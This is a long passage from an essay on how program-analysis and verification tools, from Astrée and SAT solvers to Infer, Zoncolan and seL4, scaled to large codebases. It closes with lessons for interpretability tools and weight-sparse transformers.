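Cousot and colleagues designed Astrée for one family of C programs and expected it to be imprecise on others. Programs in that family are unusually regular because other software generates most of their code from diagrams and they use no recursion or dynamic memory.

Four or five people worked on Astrée for about seven years, or roughly 30 person-years, which is more than the whole seL4 project took. Bertrane and colleagues say that developing it and adapting it to the first family of Airbus programs took three years. A second family in the same field was easier because the team could reuse much of the work. The third application was a 14,000-line program based on the safety software of a European cargo spacecraft. It was far smaller than the Airbus programs, but it used quaternions, a way of representing rotations, and Astrée needed a new abstraction for them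 before it could analyze the program without false alarms.

Programs that run several tasks at once were even harder to analyse. The team built a separate version for them, AstréeA, and tried it on 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. ANR's *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency, reports that after four years AstréeA could analyse all of the code but still raised many alarms.

Delmas and Souyris warn that even when a program is familiar, any change to its code may make the analysis too imprecise for the tool's users to repair. The tool's developers then have to step in. Delmas and Souyris conclude that such a tool needs a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship".

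I therefore read the growth from 132,000 lines to a million as evidence about one family of programs, not about software as a whole. That growth also came at least 26 years after the theory. The theory guaranteed that any abstraction built by its rules would be sound, but it did not specify which abstraction to build. People found the right ones by looking at alarms and using their knowledge of control systems. If interpretability depends on abstractions in the same way, a method that works on one kind of model or behaviour may need a lot of new work for the next, even when the next model is smaller.

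### Where pointers can point

Pointer analysis scaled with less tailoring to particular programs. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of another variable. If a program writes through pointer p, a sound analyser has to assume that anything p might point to has changed. Without a good list of p's possible targets, it must discard most of what it has established about the program.

Lars Ole Andersen described an influential method in his 1994 thesis. It ignores the order in which statements run and builds one set of possible targets for each pointer. Take four assignments:

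```
p = &a
q = &b
r = p
r = q
```

Here &a means the location of a. Andersen's method puts a in the set for p and b in the set for q. The assignments r = p and r = q mean that everything in p's set and q's set must also be in r's. So p can point only to a, q only to b, and r to either. In a real program, pointers can point to other pointers, so adding to one set can create new links between others. The tool therefore repeats the process until nothing changes. In the worst case, the time grows with the cube of the program's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. Andersen tried the method on programs of up to a few thousand lines.

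Two years later Bjarne Steensgaard, at Microsoft Research, found a much faster method that also ignores the direction of assignments. After r = p, it permanently merges the targets of r and p into one group. In the example, the two assignments to r put a and b in the same group, so the analysis lists both as possible targets of all three pointers and cannot establish that p and q never point to the same variable. But it processes each assignment only once, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the program's size. Steensgaard could analyse programs of tens of thousands of lines within seconds.

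For a few years, anyone with a large program had to accept the less precise answer. Then researchers found ways to speed up Andersen's method. An important one is to merge sets that form a cycle. If p's set must contain q's, q's must contain r's, and r's must contain p's, then all three sets are equal, and the tool can store and update them as one without losing precision. Nevin Heintze and Olivier Tardieu reported in 2001 that they could analyse about a million lines of C in less than a second, with the simplification that they treated a given field of a data structure as a single variable across all copies of that structure. In 2007 Ben Hardekopf and Calvin Lin found faster ways to detect cycles and tested them on six programs, ranging from 169,000 lines to the 2.17 million lines of the Linux kernel.

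The precise method went from thousands of lines to a million in about seven years, much faster than abstract interpretation went from theory to Airbus. This was partly because the question was narrower and the same for every C program, so each improvement helped everyone who used the method. Both cases depended on finding details that a particular question did not need. Andersen could discard the order of statements because a list of possible targets can be useful without it. The order does matter for a question such as whether a program uses memory after freeing it, so an analyser has to keep track of it and do more work.

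## Search: model checkers and logic solvers

The rule that a program must never release a lock it doesn't hold also depends on the order of events. Model checking tests such rules by searching every state a system can reach, where a state is the values of all its variables at one moment. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed the method in the United States in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis proposed essentially the same one in France.

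A model checker starts from the initial states, follows every possible step, and stops when no step leads to a new state. The set of states it found is an invariant, because it contains the initial states and no step leads out of it. The model checker finds this invariant by searching, whereas the seL4 team had to find theirs themselves. If the tool reaches a state that breaks the rule, it reports the path that led there. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis say in *Turing Lecture* that these counterexamples are so valuable in debugging that some people use model checkers only for them.

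### State explosion

A system with n two-valued variables can have 2^n states. Twenty variables give about a million states, which a tool can list. Thirty give about a billion, and a hundred give more than 10^30. The state counts of separate processes also multiply, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion combined states. Emerson and colleagues explain that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method can avoid this explosion in the worst case. Progress therefore came from methods that work on particular kinds of system.

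One such method applies when processes run independently. Ten events in ten different processes can happen in 3,628,800 orders, but if the events don't affect each other, every order ends in the same state and the tool often needs to follow only one.

The breakthrough for circuits came in 1987, when Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could describe a whole set of states with a formula instead of listing them one by one. The formula "a is true", for instance, describes half of all conceivable states, however many there are. The model checker can then work out in one operation every state that follows from those in the set.

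McMillan stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are like flowcharts that check variables in a fixed order and merge identical parts. For example, the diagram for "(a and b) or (c and d)" checks a first, then b if a is true. If both are true, the formula is true. Otherwise, the diagram moves on to c and d. It contains four checks in total, while a full table would have 16 rows.

The order of the questions greatly affects the diagram's size. If a and c come before b and d, the diagram needs six questions, because it must keep separate branches for each combination of a and c. With 20 pairs instead of two, it needs 40 questions if partners stay together, but about two million if the first members of all the pairs come before any of the second members.

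Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, tried the method on simple pipelines, which are circuits that work on several instructions at once in successive stages. The largest had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. A smaller one, with 8-bit registers and a single operation, took 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The diagrams grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, because a fixed amount of information passed from each bit position to the next. Multiplication lacks this property, and the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order the variables are in.

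Later refinements raised the record from 10^20 states to more than 10^120. Representing 10^20 states takes 67 two-valued variables and 10^120 takes 399, so the number of variables had grown about sixfold. I think this is the fairer measure of size, since it is closer to the amount of circuitry that engineers had to design. According to Biere (2003), several major hardware companies had by then made the method part of their quality assurance. That was about a decade after its introduction and two decades after the first papers on model checking. Memory still limited the size of the circuits they could check.

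### Looking only a few steps ahead

In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs?* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed asking the weaker question of whether the system can break the rule within k steps. They turned this into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

Their example is a register of three bits. At each step the bits move along one place and a new bit enters at the end. The new bit should always be 0, so that the register reaches 000 after three steps, but a design error makes it 1. To look two steps ahead, the tool creates nine variables, one for each bit at each of three moments. The formula requires that

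- each moment follows from the one before by the circuit's rules
- the last moment leads back to one of the three, so the run can repeat forever
- the register is never 000.

Setting all nine variables to 1 satisfies the formula. The solver has found a fault, because a register that starts at 111 stays there.

Emerson and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 latches, or one-bit memory cells, in which bounded model checking found a 37-step route to a bug in 69 seconds, using a formula with four million variables. But if the solver finds no bug within 37 steps, there may still be one at step 38. Checking enough steps would prove that there is no bug, but working out how many are enough is often too hard. Despite this limit, Clarke thought in 2009 that bounded model checking was probably the most widely used form of model checking, so many engineers were evidently willing to accept the weaker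 guarantee. Later tools such as IC3 use SAT solvers to prove some properties for runs of any length.

### How a solver learns from a conflict

SAT solvers were what made this possible. They work on formulas made of clauses, each of which is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Suppose a formula contains these three clauses, along with others that mention b:

```
1.  not a  or  not c  or  d
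2.  not a  or  not d  or  e
3.  not c  or  not d  or  not e
```

The solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c. Clause 1 now forces d to be true, and clause 2 forces e to be true. But then every alternative in clause 3 is false, so at least one guess was wrong.

Solvers of the early 1990s undid the last guess, set c to false and carried on. If they later changed b, they could set c to true again and run into the same conflict. With 30 irrelevant variables between a and c, they could repeat it up to a billion times.

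A modern solver works out why the conflict happened. Clause 3 failed because c, d and e were all true. Clause 2 had forced e because a and d were true, and clause 1 had forced d because a and c were true. So a and c are enough to cause the conflict, and b played no part. The solver adds the clause "not a or not c", goes straight back to its guess about a, and sets c to false. It will never again try making both a and c true, whatever the other variables are.

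GRASP, a solver from 1996, introduced this design. In 2001 Chaff made it much faster, partly by checking each clause less often. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its alternatives are false, so Chaff watched just two alternatives in each clause and ignored the clause until one of them became false. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports that solvers of this kind were up to a hundred times faster than any other approach on formulas from bounded model checking.

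When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can also write out a proof that a separate program can check. One such proof, which settled a problem about Pythagorean triples, took up 200 terabytes. That is too long for a person to read, but a computer could still verify every step.

### Better algorithms or faster machines

Computers also became much faster over this period. To separate the two effects, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old and new solvers on old and new machines. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a Xeon server from 2019. Three solvers from each period were run on 200 formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. The table gives the average number solved.

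| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The old solvers solved 27 more formulas on a new machine, and new solvers solved 41 more on the old machine. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The new machine therefore added 97 formulas for the new solvers but only 27 for the old ones, so it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the progress to hardware.

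New solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new machine. But the two combinations tie at 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the same experiment to claim that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is more than these figures support.

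The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and had often been used to tune solvers, so they probably favoured the new ones. The choice of old solvers had the opposite effect, because all three already learned from conflicts. The researchers also tried solvers without GRASP's design, which solved fewer than 20 formulas even on the new machine.

Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. His conflict-learning solver solved 31 formulas on the 1999 machine. His basic search solver solved only 4 on the 2019 machine, but 45 when another program simplified the formulas first. Even with one programmer's solvers, which combination does better therefore depends on whether we count the simplification as part of the algorithm. The experiment counted formulas solved within a time limit, so it doesn't give a yearly rate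 of improvement that we could apply to another field.

### Why hard problems are often easy

None of this removed the worst case. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every formula would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some formulas provably take exponentially long with the kind of reasoning in the example above, which combines clauses to get new ones. *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) gives the pigeonhole principle as an example. Eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. A person can see this by counting, but a proof that only combines clauses grows exponentially with the number of holes.

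Yet Buss also notes that solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. This is compatible with the worst case, which concerns only the hardest formula of each size. The formulas engineers produce are a tiny and unusual fraction of all formulas, and a common view is that they contain hidden structure that solvers exploit. For example, if the parts of a circuit have few connections between them, a conflict may depend on only a few variables, and the clause learned from it will rule out many combinations at once.

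However, nobody has a complete explanation. Researchers have found measures of structure that correlate with solving time, but a formula with a good score can still be hard. They have also designed algorithms that are provably fast on certain structures, but these are not the solvers people use.

*SAT Solvers* (2009) recounts that Clarke and others said at a workshop that their solvers easily handled all the instances that arise naturally in practice. I think this is too generous. Solvers still do poorly on some formulas from cryptography, which also arise in practice, and on some random ones. Cryptographers try to make their functions hard to reverse, whereas circuit designers usually want circuits they can reason about. There may also be a selection effect, since engineers stop giving a tool the kinds of problems they know it fails on. Researchers have also applied solvers to neural networks,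 but success on circuits is therefore only weak evidence about how well solvers will work there, because ordinary training aims to make a network perform well, not to make it easy to analyse.

### From circuits to device drivers

Software was harder to search than hardware. A C program can nest function calls without a fixed limit and create new data as it runs, so it may have infinitely many states. In early 2000, Microsoft Research began the SLAM project to check whether C programs use an external library correctly (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*). Its main application was device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware such as printers and network cards.

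SLAM replaces the program with an approximation that keeps only a few true-or-false facts. Suppose the rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation, and the code is

```
if x > 0 then acquire the lock
copy some data
if x > 0 then release the lock
```

At first, SLAM tracks only whether the driver holds the lock, not the value of x, so it treats both outcomes of each test as possible. It finds a path that skips the first line and releases a lock the driver never acquired.

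SLAM then checks this path against the real program. The path requires x > 0 to be false at the first test and true at the second, but nothing changes x in between, so the path is impossible. SLAM adds the condition "x > 0" from this contradiction to the approximation and searches again. This time it finds no path that breaks the rule, and since the approximation is sound, the real program obeys the rule too.

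The Astrée team had made such refinements by hand, and SLAM automated them for one kind of fact. But the process may never end, and in practice SLAM could not prove properties that depend on invariants of complex linked data structures.

Microsoft built SLAM into a tool called Static Driver Verifier. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes a run that checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The drivers had 450,000 lines in total, but the largest had only about 30,000. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and over 97% of them gave a useful answer. During Windows 7 development, the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though engineers ran it after all their other tools.

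About nine years passed between the start of SLAM and the version released with Windows 7 in 2009. Much of the work lay outside the search, because the team also had to write the rules and a simplified model of the Windows functions that drivers call. A senior manager complained early on that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." By 2009 there were more than 210 rules, about 150 of which had been written or revised by software engineers or interns without training in formal verification. Each rule applied to thousands of drivers, so the effort per driver was small. The seL4 team, by contrast, wrote a long specification for a single kernel.

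The results were best where the rules had influenced the design of the driver interface. For a newer family of drivers, Microsoft wrote the rules while designing the interface, and tried to change the interface when a rule was hard to express. Only 2% of the reported defects in these drivers were false, compared with 10% in the older family, and 0.04% of checks ended without an answer, compared with 3.5%.

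SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. Despite SLAM's success, Microsoft has retired Static Driver Verifier in favour of CodeQL, which treats code as a database that developers can search with queries. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says that CodeQL works on a broader set of driver projects, has a dedicated team, and lets developers write their own queries. It also acknowledges that CodeQL could not yet provide all the same checks.

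## Analysing parts separately and accepting missed faults: industrial codebases

The largest driver SLAM checked had about 30,000 lines of code. By 2019 Facebook's website had more than 100 million, and programmers changed it thousands of times a day. Tools for codebases of this size analyse each procedure (a named piece of a program that other pieces can call) on its own and miss some faults.

Compositional analysis gives each procedure a summary of what it needs from its callers and what it guarantees in return. At each call, the tool uses the summary instead of analysing the procedure again. Hoare's rules already let proofs combine in this way, but someone had to write the specifications. A large codebase can have more than a hundred thousand procedures, so the tool has to find the summaries itself.

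Pointers made it hard to analyse a program's parts separately. *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2011) deals with shape analysis, which tracks how a program's pointers link pieces of memory into lists and other structures. A tool can use this information to prove that a program never reads through a null pointer or frees the same memory twice. Astrée avoided the problem because the programs it analysed created no new data structures while running. Earlier shape analyses had mostly handled tens or hundreds of lines, and reached 10,000 only with much effort and for similar programs. Someone also had to study each program for days or weeks beforehand to describe the memory it expected.

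### How a tool finds a summary

Infer, the analyser that grew out of this research, originally used separation logic. As Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* explains, this logic has a symbol, ∗, that means "and separately". It joins two statements about different parts of memory. Suppose the procedure append(x, y) moves everything in list y to the end of list x. Its summary is:

- It needs list(x) ∗ list(y), so x and y must be lists that share no memory.
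- It guarantees list(x).

The lists must be separate because if x and y were the same list, append could link the end of the list to its own beginning, and any code that later searched for the end would run forever.

Now the tool analyses a second procedure, which has no specification:

```
build(y)
    x := a new list with one item
    z := a new list with one item
    append(x, y)
    append(x, z)
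    return x
```

1. The tool starts by assuming nothing about memory. After the first two lines it has list(x) ∗ list(z).
2. The first call needs list(x) ∗ list(y), but the tool has nothing about y. It adds list(y) to what build needs from its own callers and carries on. The call doesn't touch z, so afterwards the tool has list(x) ∗ list(z).
3. The second call needs list(x) ∗ list(z), which is exactly what the tool has. Afterwards it has list(x).
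4. The summary of build is therefore that it needs list(y) and returns a list.

In step 2 the tool had to find two things at once, the part that was missing and the part that was left over. Calcagno and colleagues, who give a very similar example, call this bi-abduction. The tool fills in both blanks in

what it has ∗ **missing** ⊢ what the call needs ∗ **left over**

where ⊢ means "implies". In step 2 this becomes

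list(x) ∗ list(z) ∗ **list(y)** ⊢ list(x) ∗ list(y) ∗ **list(z)**.

The summary of build covers only the memory that build uses. A caller with a million other objects in memory can use the same short summary, because separation guarantees that build does not change those objects.

If a loop goes through a list, the tool first finds that the loop needs one item, then two, then three, and would continue forever. To avoid this, it guesses that a list of any length will do, since few programs work on three items but fail on four. It then analyses the procedure again from that starting point and discards the guess if the check fails. On a standard program that merges two sorted lists, every guess failed and the tool found no usable summary.

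### Why the cost follows the change

Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype on a Linux kernel with 3 million lines and 143,768 procedures. The run took 2 hours and 40 minutes on one processor core, or about 0.07 seconds per procedure. When code changes, such a tool has to reanalyse the changed procedures, but it needs to revisit their callers only if the changed procedures' summaries are different. At the same average speed, reanalysing 20 procedures would take less than two seconds, even if the rest of the kernel were ten times as large.

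Infer's running time is roughly independent of the size of the codebase when it analyses a small change, but the first run still has to visit every procedure. The claim in Infer's own explanation that the tool scales independently of code size is therefore too strong. At Facebook, a full run on an app could take more than an hour, while a run on a change took about 15 minutes on average, including the time to fetch and build the code.

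With seL4, by contrast, even a small change could require a lot of new proof, because the kernel's invariants connected distant parts of memory. Summaries stay short when a procedure's safety depends mostly on the memory it touches, but many properties people care about are less local.

The Linux result was also partial. The tool found a usable summary for 60% of the procedures, and on twelve other programs the figure ranged from about 40% to 68%. When it failed on one procedure, it could still succeed on others, so it could analyse Linux before every difficulty had been solved. But a summary proves a procedure safe only for callers that supply what it needs. The tool also ignored the possibility of several tasks running at once, and it assumed that unknown library procedures had no side effects.

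Analysing parts separately can be less thorough, as a smaller test shows. An earlier tool had analysed a 10,000-line Windows driver as a whole and, after the team fixed the faults it found, proved that the driver made no pointer errors. The compositional tool found summaries for all 121 procedures, but one summary excluded many of the paths through the code, so Calcagno and colleagues did not claim to have verified the driver as thoroughly as the earlier tool had. Shape analysis had grown from 10,000 lines to 3 million in about three years, but the 3-million-line result consisted of proofs about 60% of the parts rather than a proof about the whole program.

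### From proofs to bug reports

The researchers founded Monoidics in 2009, and Facebook bought the company in 2013. According to *Outcome Logic* (2024), Infer then turned out to be better at finding bugs than at proving their absence. Some proofs took too much computation, and others could not succeed because the code contained bugs. But a failed proof is poor evidence of a bug, since the approximation may just have been too rough.

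The Infer team therefore built a new analysis, Pulse, on a different logic. The original summaries covered everything a procedure might do, and sometimes more. Pulse's summaries include only things the procedure can do, but may leave some out. For example, a procedure with 20 independent if-statements has about a million paths. Proving the procedure safe requires accounting for all of them, usually by merging them, and merging causes false alarms. Pulse can follow a few paths and ignore the rest, and any fault it finds on those paths is in principle real.

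An earlier paper, *Outcome Logic* (2023), says this method scales in large part because it is free to drop cases. Pulse also uses incomplete descriptions of some library functions, which *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) lists as one of four shortcuts that let Pulse scale. In 2026, version 1.3.0 of Infer removed the original bi-abduction checker and directed users to Pulse.

The Infer team also gave up on proof in another part of the tool because of a deadline. In early 2016 the team began RacerD, which was meant to prove that a program has no data races. These occur when two tasks use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Ten months later, engineers who were about to make Facebook's Android app run several tasks at once asked for help. The proof tool was still a year from release, so the team quickly built one that reported likely races instead. They later proved that, under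 certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races, but not that it finds every race. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD's reports in the year to March 2018.

Infer covered tens of millions of lines by 2019, and *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that developers had fixed over 100,000 of the issues Infer raised since 2014. Many of these faults would have been hard to see from one procedure alone. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found a null pointer error that came from a chain of calls five procedures deep, along a path of 61 steps. In 2017, more than half the fixes for null pointers, data races and security issues were for faults that spanned more than one procedure.

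### Zoncolan and the faults nobody knows about

Facebook's other large analyser, Zoncolan, looks for security faults in the code behind its website. It analyses all 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server, partly because its summaries record very little.

In an example for Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019), one procedure takes a username from a web request and passes it to a second, which puts it into the address to which a form sends its data. An attacker who gives "../../users/delete_user/" as the username can turn a form for adding someone to a group into one that deletes an account. Zoncolan's summary of the first procedure records that the username comes from outside, and its summary of the second records that the username reaches the form's address. When it combines the summaries, it finds that an outsider can control the address and raises an alarm, without needing the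 username's value.

The team began with a list of past security failures and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. By 2019 Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers. The team knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed.

These results are impressive, but neither figure measures the share of all severe bugs that Zoncolan finds. The 43.3% is a share of the bugs that people or tools detected. The 11 misses include only bugs that were found another way and belonged to a category for which Zoncolan already had a rule. Facebook's announcement credits the tool with a low rate of missed faults. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* takes the better position and makes no claim about that rate, because nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered.

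### The same reports at a different time

When Facebook first used Infer, it ran the tool overnight on the whole Android codebase. The team assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, yet developers fixed almost none of the issues. The team then made Infer comment on each change during code review, when other programmers read the change before it joins the main codebase. Developers now fixed over 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same.

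Developers explained that an overnight report interrupted whatever they were doing and often concerned code they no longer worked on. During review, they were already thinking about the code.

Timing was probably only one of the causes. The two sets of bugs also differed, because the overnight list covered old code and the comments covered new changes. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers there considered 74% of the issues the compiler caught in new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those in code that had already joined the codebase. Testing and review had presumably already removed many of the worst faults from the older code. In 2009 hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool for Java programs. They fixed only 640, or 16%, even though many of the rest were genuine bugs.

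Facebook's first trial was small, and its two conditions differed in more than timing. But the fix rate changed so much that the number of bugs a tool finds is clearly a poor guide to its benefit.

### Selling a tool that misses faults

Coverity began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002 and chose from the start to let it miss faults. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* recounts that the tool skipped whatever was too hard to analyse or caused too many false alarms, including whole files. This was controversial among researchers around 2000, but it let the company handle the easy cases first. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code in total, had bought licences.

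Much of Coverity's work had little to do with analysis. Each customer's compiler accepted its own variant of C, and Coverity kept a full-time team of engineers just to make its tool read them all. In a sales trial, the tool had to find convincing bugs within hours in code that nobody at Coverity had seen.

Customers began to ignore Coverity's tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false alarms, so the company aimed for less than 20%. Customers also tended to label a correct report as false if they didn't understand it. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors because it could find the errors but could not explain them to enough of its users.

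Even improvements to the tool could upset customers. After one company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors the tool had found, a new version reported 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the new count hid his team's progress and because the old version had missed so many errors. Coverity tried to keep the change in reported errors below 5% per release, which ruled out many techniques that would have improved the analysis.

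Missed faults attracted far less attention than false alarms. A mistake in Coverity's earlier research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Users complain about false alarms but seldom know which faults a tool has missed, so a company that responds to complaints will tend to make its tool report fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

### Google's limits on false alarms

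Google had about two billion lines of code in 2018 and used much simpler checks. One of them looked for a mistake in calls to a Java procedure that takes a value and an error message, and stops the program if the value is missing. Programmers sometimes swapped the two, so the procedure checked the message, which was always there. A tool can spot this mistake by looking at a single line of code.

Google judged these checks by their "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer took no useful action. A correct warning counted against a check if it confused people, but a mistaken one did not if it led someone to improve the code. Checks that ran during code review could have at most 10% effective false positives. Checks in the compiler could have none, because they stop the program from building. Anyone adding a compiler check had to fix every existing case in the codebase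 before switching it on.

Google puts the overall rate during code review at just under 5%. Its click counts give a similar figure, with about 250 clicks a day on "Not useful" and more than 5,000 on "Please fix". The counts leave out warnings that people ignored without clicking.

Almost all of these checks analyse one procedure at a time, so they would miss the OpenSSL and Zoncolan examples above. Google thought analysis across procedures was technically feasible for its codebase, but decided not to invest in it because there were still plenty of simple checks to add.

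### What the number of lines leaves out

The largest sizes belong to the tools that establish the least:

| Method | Lines of code | What it covers | What it means if the method finds no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's proof | about 10,000 | Everything in a detailed specification | The code meets the specification, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| Astrée | about 1 million | Runtime errors | There are none, if the tool's assumptions hold |
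| Infer | tens of millions | Memory faults, data races and some other kinds | There may still be some |
| Zoncolan | over 100 million | Flows of outside data that match a rule | There may still be some |
| Google's checks | about 2 billion | Known mistakes, mostly within one procedure | Those mistakes are probably rare, but others may be common |

Measured in lines of code, the increase in scale from seL4 in 2009 to Google in 2018 is equivalent to doubling every six months. This apparent growth comes from replacing a proof of correct behaviour with a search for familiar mistakes, and no single method improved at anything like that rate.

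The line counts also measure different things. Coverity's billion lines belonged to about 700 customers, an average of roughly 1.4 million lines each. Google's two billion lines were in one codebase, but its checks rarely spanned more than one procedure, so the total describes very many small analyses. Infer had to follow values through many procedures, which is harder even in a much smaller program.

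Companies accepted weaker guarantees on large codebases for business reasons as well as technical ones. Some of Infer's proofs needed too much computation, but RacerD's developers gave up on proof because colleagues needed a tool sooner, Coverity dropped checks that its customers misunderstood, and Google had cheaper work to do first. The table therefore shows which guarantees companies found worth paying for, and stronger ones may have been possible at some of these sizes for more money.

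A tool that can miss faults is still useful for some purposes. Facebook benefited from 100,000 fixes even though Infer left other bugs in place, and an interpretability tool used for monitoring could be useful in the same way. But such a tool cannot show that a program or model has no fault of a certain kind, because it may have skipped the relevant part, however much it covered.

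## Building programs and networks so that they can be analysed

Analysers for large codebases skip code that is too hard for them, which weakens their guarantees. Developers can keep the guarantee by not writing such code, though this limits how they can program. Microsoft took this approach when it changed a driver interface to suit SLAM's rules, and the seL4 team designed a whole kernel this way.

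### A kernel designed for its proof

The seL4 designers were strictest about concurrency. Suppose an interrupt can arrive between steps A and B of a kernel. Then A must leave memory in a state that every interrupt handler can rely on, and every handler must preserve whatever B needs. If interrupts can arrive anywhere, someone has to prove this for every step in the kernel.

seL4 therefore keeps interrupts switched off almost all the time and checks for them only at a few chosen points. If one is waiting, the kernel leaves the current operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again, so the proof doesn't have to cover resuming halfway through. Most operations are short enough to need no such point. The exception is deleting objects, which can take arbitrarily long. The 2009 design also assumed a single processor.

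Memory management mostly moved out of the kernel. Authorised programs decide how to divide up memory, and the kernel only carries out their requests. The proof has to show that a new object fits into free memory and overlaps nothing else, but not that the programs divided memory sensibly. Users still have to trust those programs, but they can be verified separately from the kernel.

The programmers also gave up parts of C, including `goto`, unions and calls through function pointers. The most far-reaching rule was against taking the address of a local variable, which C programmers often do so that a procedure can return a large result.

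These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles to send a message through an optimised C path, against 206 for hand-written assembly in a comparable kernel on the same hardware. The C path had not been verified in 2009, but the team later proved it correct. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, while a similar kernel called Pistachio took another team about 6, so the restrictions don't seem to have slowed the programmers down. Some of the restrictions also matched existing practice, since, for speed, earlier kernels in this family already ran mostly without interruption.

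Designing for proof placed lasting limits on what the verified kernel could do, particularly on machines with several processors. Such design may matter less in future, as AI agents have since verified xv6, a teaching kernel not designed for verification.

### Restricted languages

Astrée works best on C programs without recursion or dynamic memory. An analyser can list all the variables of such a program in advance and follow every chain of calls to its end. Airbus gave up little by writing programs like this. Engineers avoid both features in flight software anyway, because these features make it hard to guarantee that a program won't run out of memory.

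SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that dates from the 1980s, has restrictions designed specifically for proof. Consider a procedure with two parameters:

```
x := 1
y := 2
assert x = 1
```

The last line is false if the caller passes the same variable as both x and y. A C analyser needs pointer analysis to rule this out. SPARK forbids such calls, so its checker can treat x and y as separate without pointer analysis.

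For decades SPARK also banned pointers, so programmers had to build lists and trees out of arrays. Later versions allow pointers under ownership rules, which let only one pointer at a time change an object. Companies have used SPARK in air traffic control and military aircraft, but they need programmers who know Ada, and they can't use the checker on their existing C code.

### A kernel that refuses what it cannot check

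Linux has a system called eBPF that lets administrators add small programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A fault in one could crash the whole machine, so when a program loads, a verifier follows the paths through it and looks for unsafe operations. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier rejects loops without a fixed limit, instructions that can never run, and programs of more than a million instructions (4,096 for users without special privileges).

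This makes it much safer to extend a kernel without restarting it. Kernel modules, the older method, get no such check. But the verifier also rejects safe programs, and developers can't dismiss its false alarms as Coverity's customers could. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that developers made only to get a safe program accepted. In 27 of them, developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache that speeds up a popular database system, needed seven programs instead of two, and passing data between them took extra time.

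Some rejections are confusing because the verifier checks the compiled program, not the source code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a two-line program that adds one to a number. The source is correct, but when it is compiled without optimisations, the verifier reports an invalid memory access.

Changes made in response to developers' complaints let the verifier accept more programs but also make it more complicated. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct, and a mistake in it can let an unsafe program through. Jia and colleagues propose dropping the verifier and requiring programs to be written in a safe subset of the language Rust. The compiler would enforce most of the rules, and the kernel would stop any program that ran too long.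 In their tests this did not slow programs down, but it requires trusting the Rust compiler.

### Training a network with few connections

A network's developers don't write its computations, so they can't ban a construct as SPARK's designers banned pointers, but they can restrict what training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. Each weight sets the strength of one connection, so a zero weight means no connection.

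After every update, the training procedure kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. It kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else in the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

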